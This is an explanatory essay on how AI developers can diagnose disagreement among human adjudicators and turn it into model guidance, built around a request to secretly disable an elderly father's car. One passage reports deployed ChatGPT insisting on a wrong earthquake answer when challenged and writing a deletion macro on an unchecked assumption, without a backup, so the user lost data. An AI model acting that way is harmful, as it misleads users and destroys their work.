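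### Changing beliefs and paying for accuracy

An experiment can show whether a belief affects verdicts. The developer shows a random half of the panel real evidence about how often older drivers discover this kind of trick. Random selection makes the two halves similar in their values, so if their verdicts then differ by more than chance would produce, the evidence caused the difference.

Suppose the evidence lowers the average estimate that the father will find out by 20 percentage points and raises the average rating by 8 points. The rating then rises 0.4 points for each point the estimate falls. Before the experiment, the six put the chance of discovery at 20% and the four at 70%. That 50-point gap would account for 50 × 0.4 = 20 points of the difference in their ratings. If the six gave an average rating of 80 and the four an average of 20, this belief explains about a third of the 60-point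 difference. If the evidence had changed the estimates but not the ratings, the estimates were probably justifications for the ratings. The calculation assumes that the evidence affected ratings only through this belief, and that the belief affects both groups' ratings equally.

Paying for accuracy addresses a different problem, which is that people may report a more extreme estimate than they hold in order to support their side. The developer can pay each adjudicator 1 − (*q* − *o*)² dollars, where *q* is the probability they state and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who really believes that the probability is *p* expects to earn

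1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. An adjudicator who believes 20% and says so expects 84 cents, while one who believes 20% but says 70% expects only 59 cents.

Paying adjudicators for accurate estimates requires a question whose answer is on record, such as the share of older drivers in a survey who had a broken-down car repaired within a week. Nobody can check what happens to an imaginary father. If the gap between the two groups' estimates narrows when they are paid for accuracy, part of it was exaggeration. Payment won't correct an estimate that an adjudicator sincerely holds because of their values.

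### Having different people supply facts and weights

A third solution is to have someone other than the adjudicators make the estimates. Hammond and Adelman did this for Denver in a study published in 1976, which Dhami and Mumpower recount. In 1974 the police department decided to replace its round-nosed bullets, which it thought too weak to stop a wounded person from shooting back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets, saying that they flattened on impact and were less likely to pass through the body or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries.

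Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and the public hearings turned into arguments for and against particular bullets. Nobody had separated what a bullet should accomplish from what each bullet would do. Hammond and Adelman thought the policy makers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and the ballistics experts were making policy badly.

Hammond and Adelman first found that the policy makers cared about stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. They then had ballistics experts rate each available bullet on all three, without asking them which bullet the police should use. Finally, they weighted the three ratings equally and combined them. The bullet with the best combined rating had more stopping effectiveness than the one in use and less risk of injury or danger to bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted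 it.

The case shows that people who disagree about an overall choice can accept one that they reach in separate steps. It was easier than most because one bullet beat the old one on all three points, so almost any set of weights would have favored the change. Weighting the three points equally was also less neutral than it sounds. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so whatever those two had in common got roughly double weight.

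In the case of the father's car, researchers who study older drivers could estimate the chance that the plan prevents a crash and the chance that he finds out. The adjudicators would decide only how much each outcome matters, and the developer would calculate the verdicts. If the verdicts still split 6 to 4, differences in the adjudicators' predictions can't be the reason. Hammond's followers recommend this division of labor, with policy makers responsible for values and technical experts for facts. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, a 1992 article, adds that people who don't use explicit methods to handle uncertainty end up mixing questions of fact and value, which causes needless disputes.

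Experts can be partisan too, as they were in Denver. The sociologist Allan Mazur tried to address this problem in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter adapted from an article with Andrew Marino and Robert Becker. Marino and Becker had testified against high-voltage power lines in New York State, and Mazur acted as a referee between them and four experts who considered the lines safe. Marino and Becker's first list of disputed facts included the claim that no likely biological effect "can be shown to be nonhazardous". Most of the other experts objected that the list was vague and untestable.

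Marino and Becker then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people who lived with the fields for as little as five years would differ from similar people who didn't in their growth, stress, nervous system and behavior, and they named measurements for each. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to say that they disagreed, and a third suggested further improvements. Marino and Becker also learned that they had been wrong to think one expert held that biological effects were impossible. But the experts who considered the lines safe refused to go on to a public debate, partly because they feared it would lend their opponents credibility.

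Mazur concludes that statements of fact don't need to be completely free of values. Removing the obvious value judgments is enough, since values that all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, do no harm.

### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Heather Douglas doubts that experts can leave values out even when they try. She rejects the ideal, held by many scientists and philosophers, that social and ethical values should play no part in scientific reasoning. Evidence is never complete, so an expert who declares something true has decided that the evidence is good enough, and how good it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

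Suppose an expert must tell the panel whether a disabled car keeps older drivers off the road. Let *L*₁ be the cost of saying yes if the answer is no, and *L*₂ the cost of saying no if the answer is yes. If the expert thinks that the probability of yes is *P*, saying yes has the lower expected cost when (1 − *P*) × *L*₁ is less than *P* × *L*₂, which means when

*P* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

An expert who sets *L*₁ at 3 and *L*₂ at 2 will say yes if they put the probability above 60%. An expert who worries more about recommending a useless deception, and sets them at 9 and 1, will say yes only above 90%. If both put the probability at 70%, they will give the panel opposite answers to what sounds like a factual question, although they agree about the evidence. A conventional threshold doesn't remove the problem. Mazur points out that under the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a study of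 radiation and cancer with a p-value of 0.06 counts as finding no effect, even though it clearly suggests one.

Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a claim needs, but not to count as evidence for it. *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* argues that such an ideal can protect the integrity of expert reasoning after the value-free ideal is abandoned, and could improve public debate.

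A common reply is that experts should report probabilities and leave the threshold to others. The two experts above would then both say 70%, and the adjudicators could apply their own values to that figure. This is another reason to ask for numbers instead of a yes or no, but a researcher still has to make choices before anyone can calculate the 70%, such as whether a man who drove once in six months had "given up driving" and how to treat families who stopped answering the survey. The developer can ask experts to list these choices and estimate how much the figure would change if they had chosen differently. If it would move from 70% to 65%, the choice hardly matters, but if it would fall to 30%, the adjudicators need to see both figures.

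## Collecting and coding adjudicators' reasons

A developer can simply ask an adjudicator why they declined to help with the father's car. In their stated reason, called a rationale, the adjudicator may mention a detail they assumed, how they read the rule, a consequence they expect or something they value. Rationales are easy to collect and can include points the developer hadn't thought to ask about. The main worry is that people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their verdicts.

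### Four ways to ask

The simplest format is a blank text box, but people often leave it empty. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), participants judged whether images were real or AI-generated, and they wrote a reason in only 57.9% of 2,720 trials. A developer should make the box compulsory and accept "I can't say why" as an answer, since people who skip it may have no reason to give.

Checklists are quicker to fill in and easier to compare. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 500 short moral cases. In some cases, anyone who judged an action wrong ticked one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and freedom. Across all cases, pairs of people gave the same verdict 88% of the time, but the principles they ticked overlapped by only 0.42 in everyday cases and 0.27 in cases about excuses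 for neglecting a duty.

The overlap is the number of principles that both people ticked divided by the number that either ticked. If one person ticks only "harm" and the other ticks "harm" and "freedom", their overlap is 0.5. These scores tend to be lower than agreement on a yes or no, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that people who reach the same verdict often choose different reasons.

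The bigger problem for a developer is that all ten boxes were moral principles. An adjudicator who declines because they expect the father to get his car repaired would have nothing to tick. With a list like this, every split would look like a disagreement about values.

Adjudicators can also highlight the words that mattered to them. For *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit comments, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators mark the words that showed whom a comment was about and what it implied about them. In the father's case, one adjudicator might highlight "secretly" and another "refuses to stop driving". Highlights show what caught adjudicators' attention, but not what they thought about it. Adjudicators also can't highlight a diagnosis that the description doesn't mention.

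Finally, adjudicators can write criteria for a good answer, as participants in OpenAI's public exercise did. A criterion such as "The model should first ask whether a doctor has seen him" shows what could change the adjudicator's mind, and it also applies to other elderly drivers. Writing criteria takes more thought than giving a one-line reason. To save effort, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes that experts explain their labels only for cases on which several AI models disagree.

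For most panels, it should work well to ask an open question first, as with questions about consequences, and then give a short checklist. The checklist should include assumptions, rules and predictions as well as values.

### Coding four rationales

Comparing rationales requires coding them, which means sorting them by the reasons adjudicators name. Adjudicators might give these four rationales in the case of the father's car.

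| Verdict | Rationale | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Help | "Someone with dementia shouldn't be driving." | Assumed detail |
| Decline | "The rule protects his interests, and he wants to drive." | Reading of the rule |
| Decline | "He'll have it fixed by Friday." | Predicted consequence |
| Decline | "It would be a betrayal of his trust." | Predicted consequence or value |

The rationale about dementia contains an assumed detail, because the description doesn't include a diagnosis. It also implies that safety matters, but so does almost any argument for helping. Coders should code what adjudicators write rather than what they take for granted, or they will code everything as a value.

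The rationale about betrayal fits two codes. The adjudicator may expect the father to find out and stop trusting his child, which is a prediction, or may think that tricking him betrays his trust even if he never learns of it, which is a value. Picking one code would be a guess, so it is better to record both and ask the adjudicator, "Would it still be a betrayal if he never found out?"

Jayaweera and Dorr use a similar scheme for language tasks, but they put everything about the annotator into one category. A developer needs separate codes for what adjudicators predict and what they value.

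Coding the reasons isn't enough to explain a split. Suppose the six adjudicators who favor helping all write "He could kill someone", and the four who decline all write "It's dishonest". These reasons don't contradict each other. The developer can show all ten both statements and ask whether each is true. If everyone agrees that the father could kill someone and that the plan is dishonest, they disagree about which matters more. If the four reply that the father is a perfectly safe driver, the two groups disagree about him, and the developer should find out whether they picture the same man.

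### Judging one another's reasons

Weber-Genzel and her colleagues tested a second round of this kind on a language task.

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

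In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents. Two others pointed out that this is only the lowest price. In the second round, the annotator who had seen a contradiction rejected that explanation, although two of the other three accepted it.

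Annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations, but 38% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that counted as an error. Agreement was initially 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers dropped explanations rejected by the annotators who wrote them, and to 0.69 when they dropped those rejected by most of the other annotators. The 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because removing unpopular answers is bound to raise agreement among the rest. Some of the rise to 0.50 may also have come from annotators being persuaded by a colleague's explanation rather than noticing their own mistakes.

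Real variation also survived. After annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, the average pair still had 1.5 acceptable labels.

For hard cases, the developer should ask whether a reason makes sense, and also whether it is true and whether it is strong enough to decide the case. An adjudicator may think "He could kill someone" is a sensible reason to help and still decline.

### Classifying disagreements

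Schouten and colleagues had annotators classify their own disagreements. First, three annotators read each Reddit comment in its thread, wrote down its main toxic implication, and answered fixed questions about that implication, such as whom it targeted and whether it described the target's behavior or nature. For 47 of the English comments, the annotators then looked at one another's answers, corrected their own mistakes, and sorted each disagreement into one of five categories. They settled each disagreement's final category by majority vote and discussion.

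| Category | Meaning | In the father's-car case |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Somebody made a mistake | An adjudicator missed the word "secretly" |
| Orthogonal | The answers differ, but all of them are correct | One declines because the plan is deceitful and another because it will fail, and each accepts the other's point |
| Conditional | The disagreement follows from an earlier one | Two people disagree about whether the plan breaks the rule, but only because they picture different fathers |
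| Subjective | People see the matter differently but accept each other's view as valid | One puts safety first and another freedom, and each finds the other's ranking reasonable |
| Disjunct | None of the other categories fits | Each thinks the other's view is simply wrong |

One comment blamed Turkey's president for abandoning secularism and asked whether an earthquake was God's punishment. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, and the other two recorded bad behavior by the president or his government. This disagreement counted as orthogonal because the comment implies both. A comment proposing to put Antifa and the Proud Boys in one jail cell to fight it out produced a disjunct disagreement. The annotators couldn't agree whether the comment was about harm to both groups, harm to Antifa, or bad behavior by both.

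Before this review, all three annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. When Schouten and colleagues counted corrected errors and orthogonal answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. These percentages exclude conditional disagreements. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and purely disjunct disagreements made up no more than 9% on any question.

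The annotators agreed less when all their answers about a comment were taken together. They matched exactly on only 4% of comments, and on 43% after the same adjustments. About a fifth of the comments still involved a disjunct disagreement. A rationale is more like a whole interpretation than an answer to one narrow question, so a developer should expect results closer to these.

The sample was also small and probably easier than average, because it included only comments on which the annotators had already agreed about the first four questions. And people who review their own disagreements may be too ready to call them compatible, especially if they want their dataset to look good. A developer could reduce this risk by having someone outside the panel classify the same disagreements.

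The "conditional" category is the most useful to borrow. If two adjudicators disagree about the rule because they picture different fathers, they don't need a clearer rule. A coder who records their disagreement about the father and their disagreement about the rule separately will count one problem twice. The "subjective" category is less useful because it covers both beliefs and values, as "subjectivity" did in Harvey and colleagues' list.

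### Coding with language models

A developer can read ten rationales in a few minutes, but a panel of 1,000 people judging 20 cases each would produce 20,000. Researchers increasingly use language models to code answers like these. Human coders can set a high standard of agreement when the answers are short and the coding scheme is well tested. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), two survey researchers coded 5,072 answers from Germans about why they took part in a survey, with a kappa of 0.91.

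Simple percentages can make a model's coding look better than it is. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) combined the codes of two AI models, with people settling some of the differences, and compared the results with those of a human coder who hadn't seen them. The human matched the final codes 93.5% of the time on one code and 94.0% on another, but kappa was only 0.41 on the first and 0.86 on the second. The difference comes from chance agreement, *P*ₑ, which kappa subtracts from the observed agreement, *P*ₒ:

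κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Given these figures, chance alone would produce about 89% agreement on the first code and 57% on the second. Chance agreement is high when a code applies to few texts, because two coders who rarely use it will nearly always agree. If only one adjudicator in 20 mentions an assumed detail, a model could miss every such rationale and still be 95% accurate. The developer should therefore calculate kappa for each code separately.

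Findings differ on how far models can replace human coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave the same texts and instructions to 13 language models, three doctoral students and a group of crowd workers. Models agreed with people more when people agreed with one another, and disagreements tended to occur on the same texts. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules.

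*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) tested whether models could identify features of rituals, such as singing in unison. Even on the feature that human coders agreed on almost perfectly, the models averaged only 0.57 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding every instance without adding false ones. On features that people often disagreed about, they averaged 0.31. The models also agreed with one another less than people did on all six features. Some of the models were fairly weak, including one that marked almost every feature as present, so the best current models may do better. Still, the two studies suggest that good results on one kind of text don't guarantee good results on another.

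Moral language can mislead a model that codes reasons. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports that many models labeled passages as moralizing whenever words like "duty" or "wrong" appeared, even in neutral descriptions. Such a model might code "It may be the right thing to do, but he'll have the car fixed by Friday" as a value, although the adjudicator declined because of a prediction. Errors like this would make value disagreements look more common than they are.

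Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because they may share the habit. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models gave exactly the same codes to 58.9% of 756 free-text answers, and a fourth model settled the rest. The paper notes that agreement between models shows the coding is reliable, not that it matches human judgment.

None of these studies sorted reasons for moral verdicts into assumptions, readings of a rule, predictions and values. A developer who wants a model to do this should have a person code a few hundred rationales without seeing the model's answers, and then compare the person's codes with the model's. Adjudicators can also check how their own reasons were coded, which the people who wrote old descriptions of rituals can't do. For example, a developer can ask an adjudicator whether they meant "betrayal" as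 a prediction.

### Predicting which arguments divide people

Even when a rationale clearly expresses a value, people may disagree about which one. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator connected the argument with equal opportunity for everyone, and another with achievement and personal security.

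The researchers trained language models to predict which arguments would divide four annotators in this way. One approach predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether they differed. Its F1 scores were only 0.25 to 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. The other approach predicted disagreement directly and scored up to 0.80. One likely reason is that comparing predicted labels requires the model to be right about several people at once.

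A developer could use a tool like this to find which rationales need a follow-up question, but not to learn why people read them differently. Predicting the source of a split is harder. Xu and Jurgens found that existing models of disagreement mostly represent differences between annotators and account too little for ambiguous items and badly designed tasks. If a developer used such a model on the case of the father's car, it might attribute the split to the adjudicators' personalities when the cause was a missing diagnosis.

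### Whether stated reasons caused the verdict

All of this assumes that the reasons people give are the ones behind their judgments. Researchers often try to ensure this by collecting reasons immediately. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyzes the VariErr data, says that explanations written during labeling capture the annotator's reasoning at the time rather than a later rationalization. Asking early helps with forgetting, but it doesn't rule out rationalization, because people can invent a reason within moments.

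In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to study moral attitudes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

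The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements, some of which said the opposite. The experimenter then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three now had the opposite meaning, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

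Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. People with strong views noticed more often, but even the most extreme ratings went uncorrected 31% of the time. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

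Raters used the transcripts to estimate where each speaker stood. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the speaker's real ratings when nothing had been changed, and 0.71 with the reversed ratings when the trick had worked. The invented arguments were therefore at least as clear as the sincere ones. This is especially worrying for anyone who codes rationales, because a coder can't expect to pick out invented arguments by reading carefully.

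This effect, known as choice blindness, has also been found in other studies. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used it to change people's religious attitudes in three studies. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reversed two political answers for each of about 2,500 Argentines in an online survey, and participants left 55% of the reversals uncorrected. But the survey moved every reversed answer only slightly past the midpoint of the scale, which probably made the reversals easier to accept. People also reported less confidence in the reversed answers, even when they didn't correct them.

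At the end of the survey, participants were told that their opinions put them closer to the candidate they opposed. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, and the difference was not significant. So people's arguments for an opinion may be much more flexible than a decision they care about. An adjudicator could likewise keep the same verdict while giving different reasons for it.

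The main objection to choice blindness is that people may notice the switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs and sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 84%, including most of those they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at switches they didn't report. Many had thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the switch was part of the experiment.

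The result was weaker in a second experiment with faces, where participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had let pass. Neither experiment tested moral opinions. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems unreliable, which also suggests that politeness or trust stops some people from mentioning switches they notice.

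If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiments implied, but that gives a developer little reason to trust the explanations people give. Ten participants in the photograph experiment never mentioned a switch, and eight of them said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They knew what they had picked but gave a false explanation because someone asked for one.

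Choice blindness shows that people can give convincing reasons that played no part in their choice, but not how often they do so when nobody has tampered with their answers. In a more encouraging recent experiment, reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), 2,159 people judged everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. Some then saw how divided the forum's users had been, how certain each side was, or both, before judging again.

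Seeing how divided others were raised the share of people who changed their verdict or lost confidence from 5.3% to 15.9%. When people explained their second judgment, they mentioned this division most often, and they mentioned the certainty of people who agreed with them more often than the certainty of people who disagreed. These explanations roughly match what had influenced them when they saw both the division and the certainty. But the match is between group averages, so any one person's explanation could still be wrong. The effect of seeing the division is also a good reason to hide the vote count when adjudicators read one another's rationales.

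### Changing what a reason names

A coder can't tell from the text whether a rationale is genuine, so the developer has to test it. A rationale counts as diagnostic if changing the factor it cites changes the verdict.

| Rationale | What the developer changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "Someone with dementia shouldn't be driving." | A doctor says the father is healthy and fit to drive | A switch to "decline" |
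| "The rule protects his interests, and he wants to drive." | The rule now protects only third parties' life and health | A switch to "help" |
| "He'll have it fixed by Friday." | There is no chance that he will get the car repaired | A switch to "help" |
| "It would be a betrayal of his trust." | In one version, there is no chance that he finds out; in another, his child tells him openly about disabling the car | A switch to "help" in either version |

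The two versions for the last rationale help show which of its possible meanings an adjudicator intended. An adjudicator who switches when the father can't find out was worried about a consequence. One who switches only when the child is open about it objects to the deceit itself. One who declines in both versions may care most about the father's freedom to choose, which neither version protects.

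A single switch is weak evidence, because people sometimes change their verdicts even when the case stays the same. With a larger panel, the developer can compare adjudicators who gave a particular reason for declining with those who declined for other reasons. Suppose 40 people wrote that the father would get the car repaired, and 28 of them switch to "help" when the description rules this out. If only 8 of 40 others switch, the rationales identified the people whose verdicts depended on the repair. If 28 of the others switch too, the repair matters to the panel, but the rationales didn't identify whose verdicts depended on it.

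Adjudicators might also switch because they can guess what the developer expects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gives some reassurance. In one experiment, 85% of participants given one hint about the hypothesis believed the researchers expected most people to say they would quit a job, compared with 32% of those given the opposite hint. The hints had no significant effect on participants' own moral judgments. But those participants hadn't just written down a reason, and an adjudicator who has just given a reason may want to appear consistent with it. Waiting a few weeks before showing the new version, and mixing it in with other cases, should help.

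The test can also miss a real reason. In the earlier example, Ben changed his verdict only when his belief and his value both changed. An adjudicator who thinks that the plan is both futile and deceitful may likewise keep declining until the developer removes both objections. When a rationale gives two reasons, the developer should change each one separately and then both together. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a verdict can reveal a reason that affected the adjudicator's judgment but not the verdict.

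## What each diagnosis changes in AI guidance

Each explanation for the disagreement over the father's car requires a different edit to the guidance, and the table gives a possible draft of each. An operator is a business that builds a product on the model.

| Diagnosis | What the developer does | Draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified case | Has the model ask, or gives an answer for each condition | "Ask why the parent is unsafe to drive. If a doctor has diagnosed dementia, help. If the parent is healthy, decline and suggest a driving assessment." |
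| Unclear rule | Rewords the rule, or ranks it against a rule it conflicts with | "Don't help users override a competent adult's choices, even to protect that adult's health." |
| Factual disagreement | Gathers evidence, states the premise and says what would reopen the question | "Decline. We assume that most drivers soon get a disabled car repaired. Review this if a good study finds otherwise." |
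| Value disagreement | Chooses a default, gives the reason and says who may change it | "Decline by default, because the father bears the cost of a mistake. Operators that work with families and doctors may allow it." |
| Noise | Collects verdicts again | No change |

The last row is easy to get wrong because a team that has just paid for a panel will want to act on the result. In the earlier example with noisy adjudicators, about a third of panels gave six or fewer "help" verdicts even though the public favored helping four to one. A developer who edited the rule after each of those panels would keep revising the guidance although nobody's opinion had changed. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to be revisable without becoming "an unstable moving target".

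### Asking for the missing detail

A model that asks about every missing detail would be tiresome to use. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and let the user correct it. Asking which Rochester they mean counts as a violation. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask what they have in mind, since a generic card wouldn't be much use.

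Suppose a wrong assumption has probability *q* and cost *L*, and a question costs the user *c*. Asking is worthwhile when

*q* × *L* > *c*

In these examples, *c*, the loss from asking, is 1. If 10% of users mean Rochester, Minnesota, and a wrong guess causes them a loss of 2, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2, so the model should guess. If the model would be wrong about the father's health 40% of the time, and a mistake causes a loss of 50, the expected loss is 20, so the model should ask. This assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the answer would change what the model does.

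OpenAI also says the model should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, which complicates the father's case. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the model should calculate it without asking whether they plan to build one. A question about the father's diagnosis isn't about the user's intent, so the rule seems to allow it. But a note beside the bomb example more broadly rules out any question the model asks to decide whether to refuse or comply. Adjudicators could easily disagree about which version applies to the father's car.

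One reason to be wary of such questions is that users can lie. Suppose that half the fathers have dementia, and that 90% of adjudicators favor helping in those cases and declining in the rest. A model that always helps will match the adjudicators' verdicts 50% of the time. A model that asks and gets honest answers will match them 90% of the time. If 30% of users with healthy fathers claim that he has dementia, the match rate falls to 78%. Asking is still much better than always helping, but the remaining mistakes affect healthy men whose children are willing to lie.

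The model could avoid the question by covering both conditions in one reply. That works well for advice, such as how to arrange a driving assessment or raise the subject with a parent who is still fit to drive. It doesn't work for the instructions, because a reply that begins "If he has dementia, disconnect the following part" gives every user the method.

Deployed models make mistakes in both directions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming unhappy, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

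In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicenter was. Without asking where the user was, ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, named a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected. In another, a user wanted an Excel macro to delete some data but didn't make clear whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and suggested no backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A third user had the opposite problem, because ChatGPT kept offering to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. It ended almost every message with the same offer over eight consecutive turns, until the user told it to stop.

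These cases show the consequences of each mistake, but not how common it is. The method would also miss the most worrying mistake in the father's case, because a user who gets instructions for disabling the car may be delighted, and the father can't complain because he isn't in the conversation.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce a related habit, the use of teasing phrases such as "If you want…". A developer that trains a model to offer fewer follow-ups should check that it still asks important questions.

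### Rewording or ranking rules

If the word "interests" caused the split, the developer needs to replace it and then check the new wording. Under OpenAI's standard, which would make a good test, a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule. Five adjudicators could each write one reply to the father's-car request that follows the new rule and one that breaks it. The other five would then say which is which.

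If two rules conflict, the company developing the model has to rank them. The Model Spec assigns each instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI come next, then those from operators (which OpenAI calls developers), then those from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

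Levels of authority don't help when two rules are on the same level. When root rules conflict, OpenAI says the model should default to inaction. This gives an answer to one conflict the stress test found in the Spec, between assuming good intentions and restricting dangerous information, since both are now root rules.

A tie-breaker may still favor one side. If the guidance had one root rule about preventing serious accidents and another against helping users deceive their families, a tie-breaker that defaults to inaction would have the AI decline to help with the car. The four adjudicators who favored declining would always get their verdict, even though no one had decided that honesty matters more than safety. The developer should work out which verdicts a tie-breaker produces before adopting it.

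OpenAI also settles some conflicts between rules one at a time. The rule against lying could clash with the rule about being warm, so the Model Spec prohibits white lies. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model should be kind but shouldn't promise that she will.

Some rules need to be split. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary, proposes splitting the rule on hazardous information into one about catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons, and another about self-harm, because one of them needs to be much harder to get around. Someone who replied guessed that this meant the rule about catastrophic harms, and disagreed. Splitting the rule revealed a dispute about priorities that the single rule had hidden.

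Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice or cybersecurity. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of more general kinds of helpfulness, but the guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. A developer with this arrangement could settle the case of the father's car in a guideline without changing the constitution.

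Operators write unclear rules too. In one of the constitution's examples, an operator tells Claude to speak only in formal English, and Claude has to work out what to do if a user wants French. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* advises operators to explain why they set such restrictions and to state whether users can change them. The same advice would help with the word "interests". A developer who adds that the rule exists to protect people's control over their own lives tells the model which reading to choose, even in cases nobody foresaw.

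### Stating the factual premise

When adjudicators disagree about what will happen, the developer should look for evidence, but the guidance may have to give an answer before good evidence is available. In that case, the guidance should state the factual premise behind its answer, so people know when to change the answer.

A promise to review the rule should specify what evidence would trigger the review, because "if new evidence emerges" is too vague. Ann favored helping if the chance of preventing a crash was above 6%, and Ben if it was above 12%. If the best available estimate is 3%, both would decline, so the developer can write "decline" into the guidance and promise to review it if a good study puts the chance above 6%, since Ann would then favor helping.

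Some rules in the Model Spec already come with a factual premise. The model may translate or summarize dangerous material that a user supplies, and OpenAI explains that the added risk is minimal because the user already has the material. OpenAI also forbids political persuasion tailored to a particular person or group, and explains that it is being cautious as its models become more persuasive. Evidence could undermine either premise, but OpenAI doesn't specify in either passage what finding would prompt a review.

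Some rules have nevertheless gone out of date. The Model Spec advised earlier models to show their work on difficult calculations before answering, but OpenAI says newer models learn to do this in training. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance written for models that came before its reasoning models.

The Model Spec also says the model should tell users when it is unsure of the facts if that would or should affect what they do, especially when a mistake could be serious. OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. The model should therefore tell a user who wants to disable the car that the plan may well fail.

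By default, though, the model should express doubt in ordinary language rather than percentages, because it is easier to read. But if the father's chance of finding out decides whether the plan is worth trying, the guidance could ask for a rough number where good evidence exists.

The model should examine users' premises too. Someone who writes "he'll never find out" is making a prediction, and the model doesn't have to accept it. The August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

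### Choosing a default when values differ

If the ten adjudicators agree on the facts and still split, the developer has to choose between having the model present both sides, letting users or operators decide, and setting a default.

The Model Spec generally has the model present both sides of moral questions. The model should describe relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance when a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal. But it should say clearly that slavery is wrong if asked whether slavery should be legal. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral about things some people consider immoral.

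Describing both views would suit a user who asks whether it is wrong to trick an elderly parent into giving up driving. It doesn't settle what the model should do when a user wants instructions, because a reply that describes both views and then explains how to disable the car still does what the six judges favored.

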